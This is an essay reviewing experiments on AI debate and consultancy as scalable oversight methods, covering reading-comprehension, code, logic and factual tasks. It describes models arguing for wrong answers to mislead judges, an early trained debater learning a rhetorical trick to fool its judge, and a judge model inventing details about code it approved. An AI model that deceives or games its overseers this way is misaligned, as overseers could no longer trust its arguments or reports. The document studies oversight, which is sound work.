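In one of the stories, people are trapped on a talking alien spaceship, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces arguments for both. Each side quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer for the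 wrong answer takes this as a hint that the masters are bounty hunters, and the writer for the correct answer objects that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

The judge can confirm from a quote that the ship talks about its masters, but no quote can show that bounty hunters never appear. If they did appear, the opponent would have a strong reason to quote the passage, so the lack of such a quote is evidence against the opponent's answer. With a single adviser, a missing quote is much weaker evidence, because a dishonest adviser would leave out whatever contradicts the answer.

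### People as debaters

The first experiments did not hide the story completely. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers read whole stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, supported by one to three short quotes. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds per question to choose an answer, during which they could search the full story. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, accuracy rose from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3% when the workers also saw the quotes, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

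One possible reason was that the two arguments did not respond to each other. Parrish and colleagues therefore ran a two-turn experiment in which they paid writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also picked the better half of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. When judges had little incentive to abstain, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly without any arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. None of these differences is statistically significant.

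In both experiments, the judges who saw no arguments could look through the story, and in the two-turn experiment they also had the quotes. The null results therefore measure only what persuasive prose adds for a judge who already has most of the evidence. Later experiments compared debate with conditions in which the judge had much less evidence.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away altogether and let the debates run longer. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotes. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, could put questions to the debaters, and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

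$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The logarithm rewards judges for reporting their real confidence, and the penalty discourages them from collecting quotes until they have read half the story. Judges needed the debates: in 91% of them, the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer.

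Michael and colleagues compared debate with assigned consultancy, in which a single consultant had twice as much space per turn. With human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 in place of the humans arguing, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. The ceiling on judges' accuracy was probably about 92.5%, which Michael and colleagues estimated from how often debaters thought a question was ambiguous or its official answer wrong.

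Consultancy looked effective with GPT-4 as the consultant because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because they could spot its clumsy lies but stayed suspicious even when it was honest. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage even if the judge doesn't ask the right question.

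Human debates revealed less of the story than human consultancies (3.5% against 5.8%) and took fewer rounds (2.7 on average against 4.0), so debate's advantage did not come from showing the judge more text. On the formula above, a judge who declared both answers equally likely at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. Only human debate did better, averaging −0.89, while human consultancy averaged −1.24.

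The ten-point lead is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the calculation treats every debate as independent, although many shared a story or a judge. Michael and colleagues also added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates, so the two conditions had somewhat different participants with different amounts of practice. They partly controlled for this, but a result at p = 0.04 needed a replication.

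### Language models as debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant. The model wrote 16 versions of each turn, and a copy of it that had not read the story picked the most convincing one. Each debate and each assigned consultancy lasted three rounds, with a limit of 900 words in total. A program compared each quote with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked it as verified or unverified. The judges were told to trust only verified quotes.

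| Judge | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The human results, except the 60% and the 89%, come from 21 judges who made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain over no help is only approximate. The 89% is the score of Pang's untimed readers on the hard subset, and Khan and colleagues expected it to be higher on their more strictly filtered questions. Debate again leads consultancy by ten points among human judges, with much stronger evidence this time. For the model judge, PGR is about 0.62 for debate and about 0.13 for consultancy, with no help as the floor and reading the story as the ceiling.

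The model judge scored only 54% in consultancy mostly because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which pushes its score towards 50%, as Michael pointed out in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Its 22-point gap between debate and consultancy therefore overstates how much an opponent helps a judge with normal scepticism. The ten-point gap for human judges is a better guide.

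Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters lead judges towards the truth or away from it. They built 20 debaters from four models by varying how many drafts each could choose from and whether it revised them after criticism. They measured each debater's persuasiveness in a tournament, using an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often the judge sided with it. The judge was more accurate when debaters with higher ratings debated copies of themselves. Persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. In consultancy, the judge was less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive.

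A likely reason is that persuading a judge in debate takes good evidence. The stronger debaters used more verified quotes and longer ones. In 67% of the debates that people misjudged, the debater for the correct answer had chosen poor quotes, which was the most common problem. Better debaters should make fewer such mistakes. But Kenton and colleagues found a weaker trend, with judge accuracy rising only modestly with debater strength on three hidden-text tasks, including QuALITY.

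### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of 16 drafts is an easier substitute for training, which pushes a debater much harder toward whatever persuades the judge. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had already used reinforcement learning on Claude 2. Two copies each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred one answer. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, was trained at the same time on golden labels.

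On 500 held-out questions, training raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%. The averages cover the same pool of debaters at each stage of the judge's training, so the 4.6-point rise comes from a better judge rather than better debaters. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' Elo ratings and the judge's accuracy. Because the judge learned from golden labels, a task without them would not allow the same gain unless judging skill carried over from other tasks.

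In the discussion under Radhakrishnan's post, a team member reported that in early runs, before the judge was trained too, the debater had learned a stylistic trick. When defending the wrong answer, it would first concede that the right one might seem correct at first glance, then claim that a closer look favoured its own. The trick stopped working once the judge was trained in parallel.

The clearest evidence on training came a year later from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate against itself for two turns. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of a speech, and training made it more likely to produce the one that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from the two earlier studies.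 Fine-tuning made it better calibrated and less inclined to agree with a consultant, and about 10% of the verdicts it was trained on were wrong. The debaters' training used no golden labels.

After training, the debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and judge accuracy on 433 test questions was 4 points higher. It also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. A consultant trained the same way became more convincing without making the judge any more accurate. It quoted 70% less (though this figure is noisy), and nearly all the quotes in its second speech repeated those in its first.

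Arnesen and colleagues also added two baselines, intermediate between consultancy and debate, to test which part of a debate accounts for its effect. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a consultancy for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

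| Protocol | What it adds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The other side's case, judged separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Each side can answer the other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points by which debate beats single consultancy thus appear before either side can respond to the other. The remaining two may not come from rebuttals either, since the debaters had trained for debate and the consultants for single consultancy. Judges were as accurate on one-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, as on two-turn debates. These debaters hardly tested Irving and colleagues' idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A claim that debate beats consultancy should therefore specify which kind of consultancy. Double consultancy is the better baseline because it isolates what the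 exchange adds.

### Does hiding the text test more than retrieval?

Debate can help a judge who cannot read the story by supplying quotes from it. Khan and colleagues measured how much of the benefit comes from the quotes by running debates with only arguments, only quotes, or both. The model judge did worst with only arguments, since a debater for the wrong answer can invent a story to fit it. It did best with only quotes, and adding arguments made it less accurate because they let the dishonest debater explain away inconvenient passages. This agrees with the null results of 2022, when quotes helped crowdworkers but arguments did not.

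The objection is that such an experiment mainly measures retrieval, meaning whether the debaters find the right sentences in a long text. Debate is supposed to solve a different problem, in which a supervisor may have every line of a proof or program and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Kenton and colleagues complained that the judge in these studies is "artificially" limited. In their own experiments on hidden-text tasks, every judge model, including the weakest, was more accurate when it read the article than when it judged a debate about it, so giving the judge the text is better than debate when that is possible.

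The choice of task also favoured debate. Khan and colleagues recommended hiding the text after finding that debate did not help their judges when nothing was hidden (covered in the next section). They also liked QuALITY because a long story contains quotes that seem to support either answer. On many other datasets, the model defending the wrong answer tended to admit it was wrong, which inflates the judge's accuracy.

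The reply is that an expert's private knowledge is like the hidden story, because the judge can inspect only the pieces the expert chooses to show. A patient can follow a doctor's summary of two clinical trials but cannot read the whole medical literature to check whether the doctor left out a third, so handing over the text would not solve the problem. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing 3.5% of the story, and the hope is that debate could do the same for a body of evidence that nobody has time to read. On this view, the story is short only so that the experimenters can know the right answer.

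This reply is convincing for knowledge found in documents, but weaker for knowledge that a model has absorbed in training and cannot trace to a source. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge may be hard to cite or verify, and that without verified quotes a dishonest debater could make up an alternative version of events. The reply also doesn't address differences in skill. Most judges can understand the decisive sentence of a science fiction story once a debater quotes it, but a judge who could not have followed a proof alone may not understand its decisive line. Hidden-text experiments are good evidence that competing advocates bring out facts that a single advocate would hide, but they provide little evidence about whether judges can follow better reasoning than their own.

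In all the consultancies described so far, the consultant was assigned an answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it prefers, and open debate, in which one debater defends the model's preferred answer and the other opposes it. On the hidden-text tasks, the model with access to the article preferred the correct answer 88% of the time, and open consultancy led to more accurate verdicts than open debate because an opponent mostly created doubt about correct answers. When the model preferred a wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in open debate than in open consultancy. Whether debate is worth using on these tasks therefore depends on how often the model that can read the text is wrong or dishonest about it.

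### What unsupervised elicitation would mean on QuALITY

If a model with the story can usually answer correctly, one could ask it to label the answers and skip the judge. An elicitation method such as ICM would give the model the story, the question and one proposed answer to label, with the same logical rule as on GSM8K. The labelling model has the same text as the debaters, so there is no information gap. Nobody appears to have published a score for this setup, but the accuracy of models that answer with the story in view gives some idea of what to expect.

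That score was 92.5% for GPT-4-Turbo, well above the 76% it reached as the judge of a debate. GPT-4-Turbo is a chat model that people had already trained to answer questions, so this is not an elicitation result. But it suggests that, with a capable and honest model, elicitation would start with a large advantage unrelated to the quality of the method.

With a weaker model, the order could change. Before self-play training, Arnesen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter debater chose correctly only 66% of the time when allowed to pick which answer to defend, even though it could read the story. Judges of debates between copies of the model reached 77% accuracy without reading the story. A judge can therefore be more accurate than the debaters' own choices. This does not prove that debate gets more out of a model than elicitation would, because the debater had learned to argue rather than to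 answer questions, and the judge was a much larger model.

The fairest way to compare the two methods is by the accuracy of their final answers when both use the same strong model, with access to the story, on the same pairs of answers. Elicitation labels each answer separately, so the experimenters would have to count whichever answer gets the higher truth score as the model's choice. This comparison shows which method more often gives the right answer to a person who has a strong model but cannot read the text. It does not show which method is better at checking answers, because the judge works from a few quotes while the labelling model has the whole story.

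PGR would be misleading here because the natural floor for elicitation is the model's zero-shot accuracy with the story, while the floor for debate is the judge's accuracy without it. Suppose a model scores 85% zero-shot with the story, 89% after elicitation, and 93% after training on golden labels. Elicitation would then have a PGR of 0.5, lower than the 0.62 for debate with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, even though its accuracy would be 13 points higher.

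To compare the methods on equal information, one could instead hide the story from the labelling model and let it read only the debate transcripts. It would then label many debates together, looking for verdicts that fit one another, while the judge decides each debate separately. This version would also be easier to run, because ICM does not work on long inputs. Eight labelled examples from eight different stories take up about 56,000 tokens, while each transcript from Khan's experiments has at most 900 words.

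## Debate and consultancy when the judge sees the whole problem

A judge who can read the whole problem doesn't need debaters to supply passages from it. Debate can help only by pointing out a mistake the judge missed or bringing in knowledge the judge lacks. This setting is closer to unsupervised elicitation, where the labelling model also sees the full problem. The evidence for debate is much weaker here. Khan and colleagues found that debate did no better than asking the judge directly on datasets with nothing hidden from the judge, though they tried this only with judges that were the same model as the debaters.

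### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test with weaker judges in 2024. They used nine tasks, with 128 questions each, and gave every question one right and one wrong answer. Three were hidden-text tasks. The judge saw the same text as the debaters in five others: GSM8K (mathematics), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (school and university subjects), GPQA (very hard science questions), and PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles). The ninth, MMMU, has college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

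Gemini Pro 1.5 served as debater and consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. They were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on all three types of task. Debate compared less favourably with the judge answering alone, and the table shows whether it made each judge more or less accurate than that baseline.

| Judge | Hidden text | Full text visible | Text and images visible |
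|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges for tasks where the judge sees the full text. The result was significant for only one of these two judges (p = 0.037), which is weak evidence that debate helps at all on such tasks.

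The logic puzzles suggest that it helped so little because judges failed to recognise correct arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict made them less accurate or had no significant effect, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

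Another possible reason is that developers train and test chat models mostly on answering questions, so the models have less training in judging arguments. Kenton and colleagues found no improvement over direct answers, but they suggest that fine-tuning models to judge debates might produce one.

### Which consultancy is the fair baseline?

As Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out, beating assigned consultancy only shows that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. A simple calculation shows how much the baseline matters. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which the consultant defends the right answer. Let $a_{\text{right}}$ be the judge's accuracy on those questions and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ the judge's accuracy on the rest. Then

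$$\text{accuracy in consultancy} = q \cdot a_{\text{right}} + (1 - q) \cdot a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose the judge believes an honest consultant 90% of the time, rejects a wrong one 40% of the time, and is right in 75% of debates. In assigned consultancy, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time ($q = 0.5$), so the judge scores 65% and debate wins by ten points. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, Gemini Pro 1.5 preferred the right answer 84% of the time. If the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, $q$ rises to 0.84, and consultancy scores 82% and beats debate by seven points. The two methods tie when the consultant is right 70% of the time. In practice, the judge would probably reject fewer than 40% of wrong consultants, because a consultant that chooses its own answer tends to be wrong on the harder questions.

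Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they compared open consultancy with open debate. They used their existing experiments, selecting the consultancies in which the consultant was assigned the answer Gemini Pro 1.5 preferred and marking the debater with that answer in each debate. On the tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and the weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy. But judges were much better in debate at noticing when the model preferred a wrong answer, as they were on the hidden-text tasks.

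Kenton and colleagues first reported lower accuracy for open consultancy than their corrected plots, from July 2024, show. A reader had pointed out that weak judges should have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant, which led the team to find a bug. They had used the weak judge's preferences, instead of the strong model's, to decide which answers counted as the consultant's choice.

The case for open consultancy comes from *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), which proposes a stronger version that trains the consultant to choose and defend whichever answer the judge will find most convincing. Let $c_c$ be the convincingness of the best case for the correct answer and $c_i$ that of the best case for the incorrect one. If $c_c > c_i$, even a consultant that wants to deceive has to defend the correct answer to earn its reward. After training, the consultant's choice is the final answer,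 and the judge is no longer needed.

Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate when judges are noisy. In one of his toy models, $c_c$ varies around a small positive number $\epsilon$ and $c_i$ around $-\epsilon$, both with a much larger standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, a judge who compares the two arguments picks the correct side only about 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict the noise does best by always choosing the side that is more convincing on average, which is the correct one. In this model, training averages out the judge's random errors, but it would also teach the consultant any systematic errors.

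Khan, who led the 2024 debate experiments on QuALITY, disputed the premise in the discussion under Roger's post. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a non-expert who heard only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge can compare the two directly and has to choose one. How convincing an argument is therefore depends on the format, and there may be no reason to expect $c_c > c_i$ when the judge hears only one side. If Khan is right, a deceptive open consultant could be wrong every time, while assigned consultancy guarantees an honest advocate on half the questions.

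Kenton's experiments cannot settle this, because nobody trained the consultant and the score was based on the judge's verdict rather than the consultant's choice. They test how well judges do with a mostly honest model.

A small experiment with people had a similar result. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 participants to answer difficult questions with help from a GPT-4 model that was right on 75% of them. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, which improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong but not their overall accuracy.

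Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to open consultancy too. A judge who always trusts today's models would score very well, although this involves no oversight at all. In their own check on a sample of GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. They propose measuring instead how much better an agent does by telling the truth:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}$$

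Here $p_{\top}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the agent score difference (ASD) is about 0.29. If the judge believes every argument, the ASD is 0 however accurate the model is, because an agent scores as well by lying as by being honest.

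They tested this on 100 GSM8K questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and gave some of the debaters a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy had a lower ASD than either giving the judge no arguments or letting it read a single argument without asking questions. They suspect that conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. This was a small demonstration with one judge model, and it assumes that a model told to defend a false answer behaves like one that has its own reasons to deceive.

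Assigned consultancy and ASD are useful for studying what would happen with a dishonest model. Open consultancy and the strong model's own answer are fairer baselines for claims about accuracy with current models. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants would serve both purposes, since readers could then calculate the result for any $q$. ASD has no counterpart in unsupervised elicitation, where no agent tries to persuade a judge, so researchers cannot use it to compare debate with ICM.

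### When a critic helps on code and logic

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline and still found large gains from debate in some cases. Their judges saw the entire problem and the proposer's solution, and in debate they also heard from a critic.

The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, two benchmarks with reliable automatic marking. In CodeContests+, a program is correct if it passes hidden tests. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

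The table shows the five pairs of models. The gain is the judge's macro-F1 in debate minus its macro-F1 in consultancy, in hundredths. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
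| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three gains are significant. For the last two pairs, the experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not smaller ones. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat this as the more robust estimate.

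Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The share of all verdicts that approved a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share that rejected a correct one changed by less than 3. This is useful if the verdicts are used as rewards, because approving wrong solutions teaches a model to produce them.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold:

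- The critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge treats the critic's claims as something to check, instead of just summarising them.

One programming problem illustrates both conditions. The task is to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or to report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is $2n - 1$, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples in the problem statement and a trivial case, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then worked through a case that neither debater had tried, with three nodes and a total of 3, and found that the program reported success even though no such tree exists.

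On another problem, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge replied with a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case, although the code contained no such case. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

Models in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but two pairs still showed no gain from debate, so that advantage is not enough. Only in those two was the critic no better at checking than the judge was alone. For the same reason, a stronger judge makes debate less useful. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter debater model, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3, and with the simpler prompt it was no longer significant.

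The critic's own opinion was about as accurate as the judge's final verdict. For the larger Qwen pair, the critic was right on 89% of the solutions and the judge on 88% after the debate. The figures were 91% and 92% for Gemini, and 78% and 81% for Claude Opus. The critic's agreement or disagreement is a true-or-false label from the strong model, so anyone willing to trust that model could have used the label directly and got nearly the same accuracy. The judge matters if the critic might be dishonest, which these experiments did not test. A comparison with unsupervised elicitation should therefore include the critic's label as a separate baseline, because otherwise debate could get credit for accuracy that the strong model could reach without it.

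Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. On the three pairs that benefited, adding rebuttals did not significantly change macro-F1, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. For the larger Qwen pair, debates with rebuttals used about twice as many tokens as those without. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that three rounds were no better than one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of turns, and they note that in the original theory of debate, extra turns matter only for more complex problems than these.

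Adding a second consultant did not make up for the lack of a critic. Elasky and colleagues tried consultancy with two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, on both Qwen pairs. Macro-F1 did not change significantly for the larger pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one. Arnesen and colleagues had found that hearing two consultants gave most of the benefit of debate on QuALITY, but their consultants argued for opposite answers. Consultants who each defend their own solution give the judge little reason to doubt either one.

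Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues derived the conditions from the same experiments they use them to explain. Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained and both failed for the other two, so the data can't show whether one condition would be enough. Those three pairs were also the most capable. Claude Opus labelled the judges' reasoning to produce the figures on checking, and no person verified a sample of its labels. The explanation is plausible but needs testing on new pairs.

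### Factual claims and prior beliefs

A judge can test a program or a grid against the problem, but checking a factual claim from a transcript alone is harder. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each question offered a true and a false statement, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for them over three rounds. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for roughly half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

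The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), which is still not much better than guessing. In assigned consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. This is better evidence that debate helps people than that it beats consultancy, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and finished only nine points higher. With fewer than 100 people in each group, a nine-point difference could easily be due to chance.

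Judges' confidence after the debate gave some indication of whether they were right. Across the debate and group deliberation conditions, they were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Model judges started with much higher accuracy, probably because their training data included many of the facts. The table shows their accuracy in percent when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

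| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

After debate, only GPT-5.2's rise (p = 0.044) and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's drop after debate has a p-value of 0.068, but its drop of about eight points after consultancy was significant, so this judge may be easy to talk out of a correct answer. GPT-5.2's p-value is barely below the 5% threshold and several models were tested, so the fairest summary is that debate did little for capable model judges and badly misled a small one.

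Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a correct or a mistaken general belief. Debate mostly reinforced the belief Claude Sonnet 4 was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the correct belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the mistaken one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the mistaken belief rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a judge that stuck to its belief may just have been following instructions.

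Carro's experiment built on an earlier one by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. According to Carro and colleagues, the earlier experiment also divided human and model judges by whether they started with mainstream or sceptical beliefs, and found that debate did better than consultancy. Its model judges with assigned personas were more accurate than both human judges and models without personas, whereas in Carro's experiment models with assigned beliefs were close to human accuracy. The human judges in Carro's study gained more from debate than those in Rahman's, but started from a lower level. Both studies found that debate can help people who begin with mistaken beliefs, but their results differ on whether model judges are a good substitute for them.

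Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less well when it has to change what the judge already believes. This fits the hidden-text results, in which judges started with no idea of the answer. It also fits Kenton's experiments, where debate did not help the weakest judge or the judge as strong as the debaters. But people and models differ in many ways besides ability, and Carro and colleagues did not vary the ability gap between judge and debaters while keeping everything else fixed. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

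### Predicting whether debate will help

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the judge and critic before using debate. The first step is to measure how well each marks solutions alone, using a small sample of the target task with golden labels. If the critic is not clearly better, debate is unlikely to help. If it is, the next step is to show the critic's assessments to the judge and see whether the judge's marks improve and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

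A test with 100 problems would be too small. It could reliably detect only macro-F1 differences of roughly 10 to 14 points or more, so it would miss most moderate advantages. The experiment with 976 problems could reliably detect differences of about 3 to 5 points.

The test should also include the strong model's own labels as a baseline. Recchia and colleagues argue that any oversight method should beat simple deference to the model it oversees. If a judge scores 85% after debate and the strong model scores 90% alone, using debate lowers accuracy by five points. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for protection against a dishonest model, but the test has to demonstrate that protection, for example by having the strong model defend wrong answers.

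Tasks also differ in whether the judge can check a good critic's points. On GSM8K, the critic can point to the line with the error, and the judge can redo the arithmetic. But a judge who can do that can often solve the problem anyway, which leaves little room for improvement. On TruthfulQA, the judge may well lack the relevant fact and cannot confirm it from the transcript. Debate looks most promising between these extremes, on problems where mistakes are hard to find but easy to confirm, like the tree-building program.

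Bad golden labels can make debate look worse than it is. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, judges approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposer's solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this largely to ambiguous problem statements and faulty tests, which marked reasonable programs as wrong. They found quality problems in 57% of the tasks. A sample used to predict whether debate will help therefore needs labels that someone has checked.

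The harder problem is that debate is meant for tasks without reliable labels, so researchers can only run the test on a similar task with known answers and hope that the result carries over. Critics' error rates differed even between the two benchmarks in these experiments. Critics wrongly rejected a correct solution in 1–2% of the grid puzzles but in 3–11% of the programming problems, where a mistaken trace through the code can convince a judge who does not run it. A critic that passed the test on grids could still mislead the same judge about programs.

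## Studies that ran several of these methods on the same data

Nobody appears to have run ICM and a two-sided debate on the same items with the same models. In the closest experiment, a group led by Jiaxin Wen, who also led the work on ICM, tested weak supervision and simpler methods related to each of the two on the same datasets. Other researchers have used debate to improve the labels in weak supervision, and in one theory of coherence, debate and ICM optimise almost the same quantity.

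### Three testbeds with a weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built three binary classification testbeds at Anthropic, covering chat preference, mathematics and code. The chat task is to judge which of two responses is better, and the mathematics and code tasks are to judge whether a solution is correct. Each testbed has some test items that resemble the training data and others that are harder or come from other sources.

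| Testbed | Training data and similar test items | Harder or unfamiliar test items |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The weak teacher is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student is Qwen3-4B-Base. As in the original work on weak supervision, the teacher learns from golden labels and then labels new items for the student, and its accuracy is the floor for PGR.

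Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand:

- training the student on all the teacher's labels
- training it only on the labels the teacher is confident about
- unsupervised elicitation that starts from the student's own zero-shot answers
- critic training, in which reinforcement learning teaches the student to write critiques that help the teacher label

They also tried a carefully optimised zero-shot prompt. Most of these baselines had a PGR of around 0.2. On chat preference, the best of the four tuned methods reached 0.23, so elicitation and critic training both closed less than a quarter of the gap.

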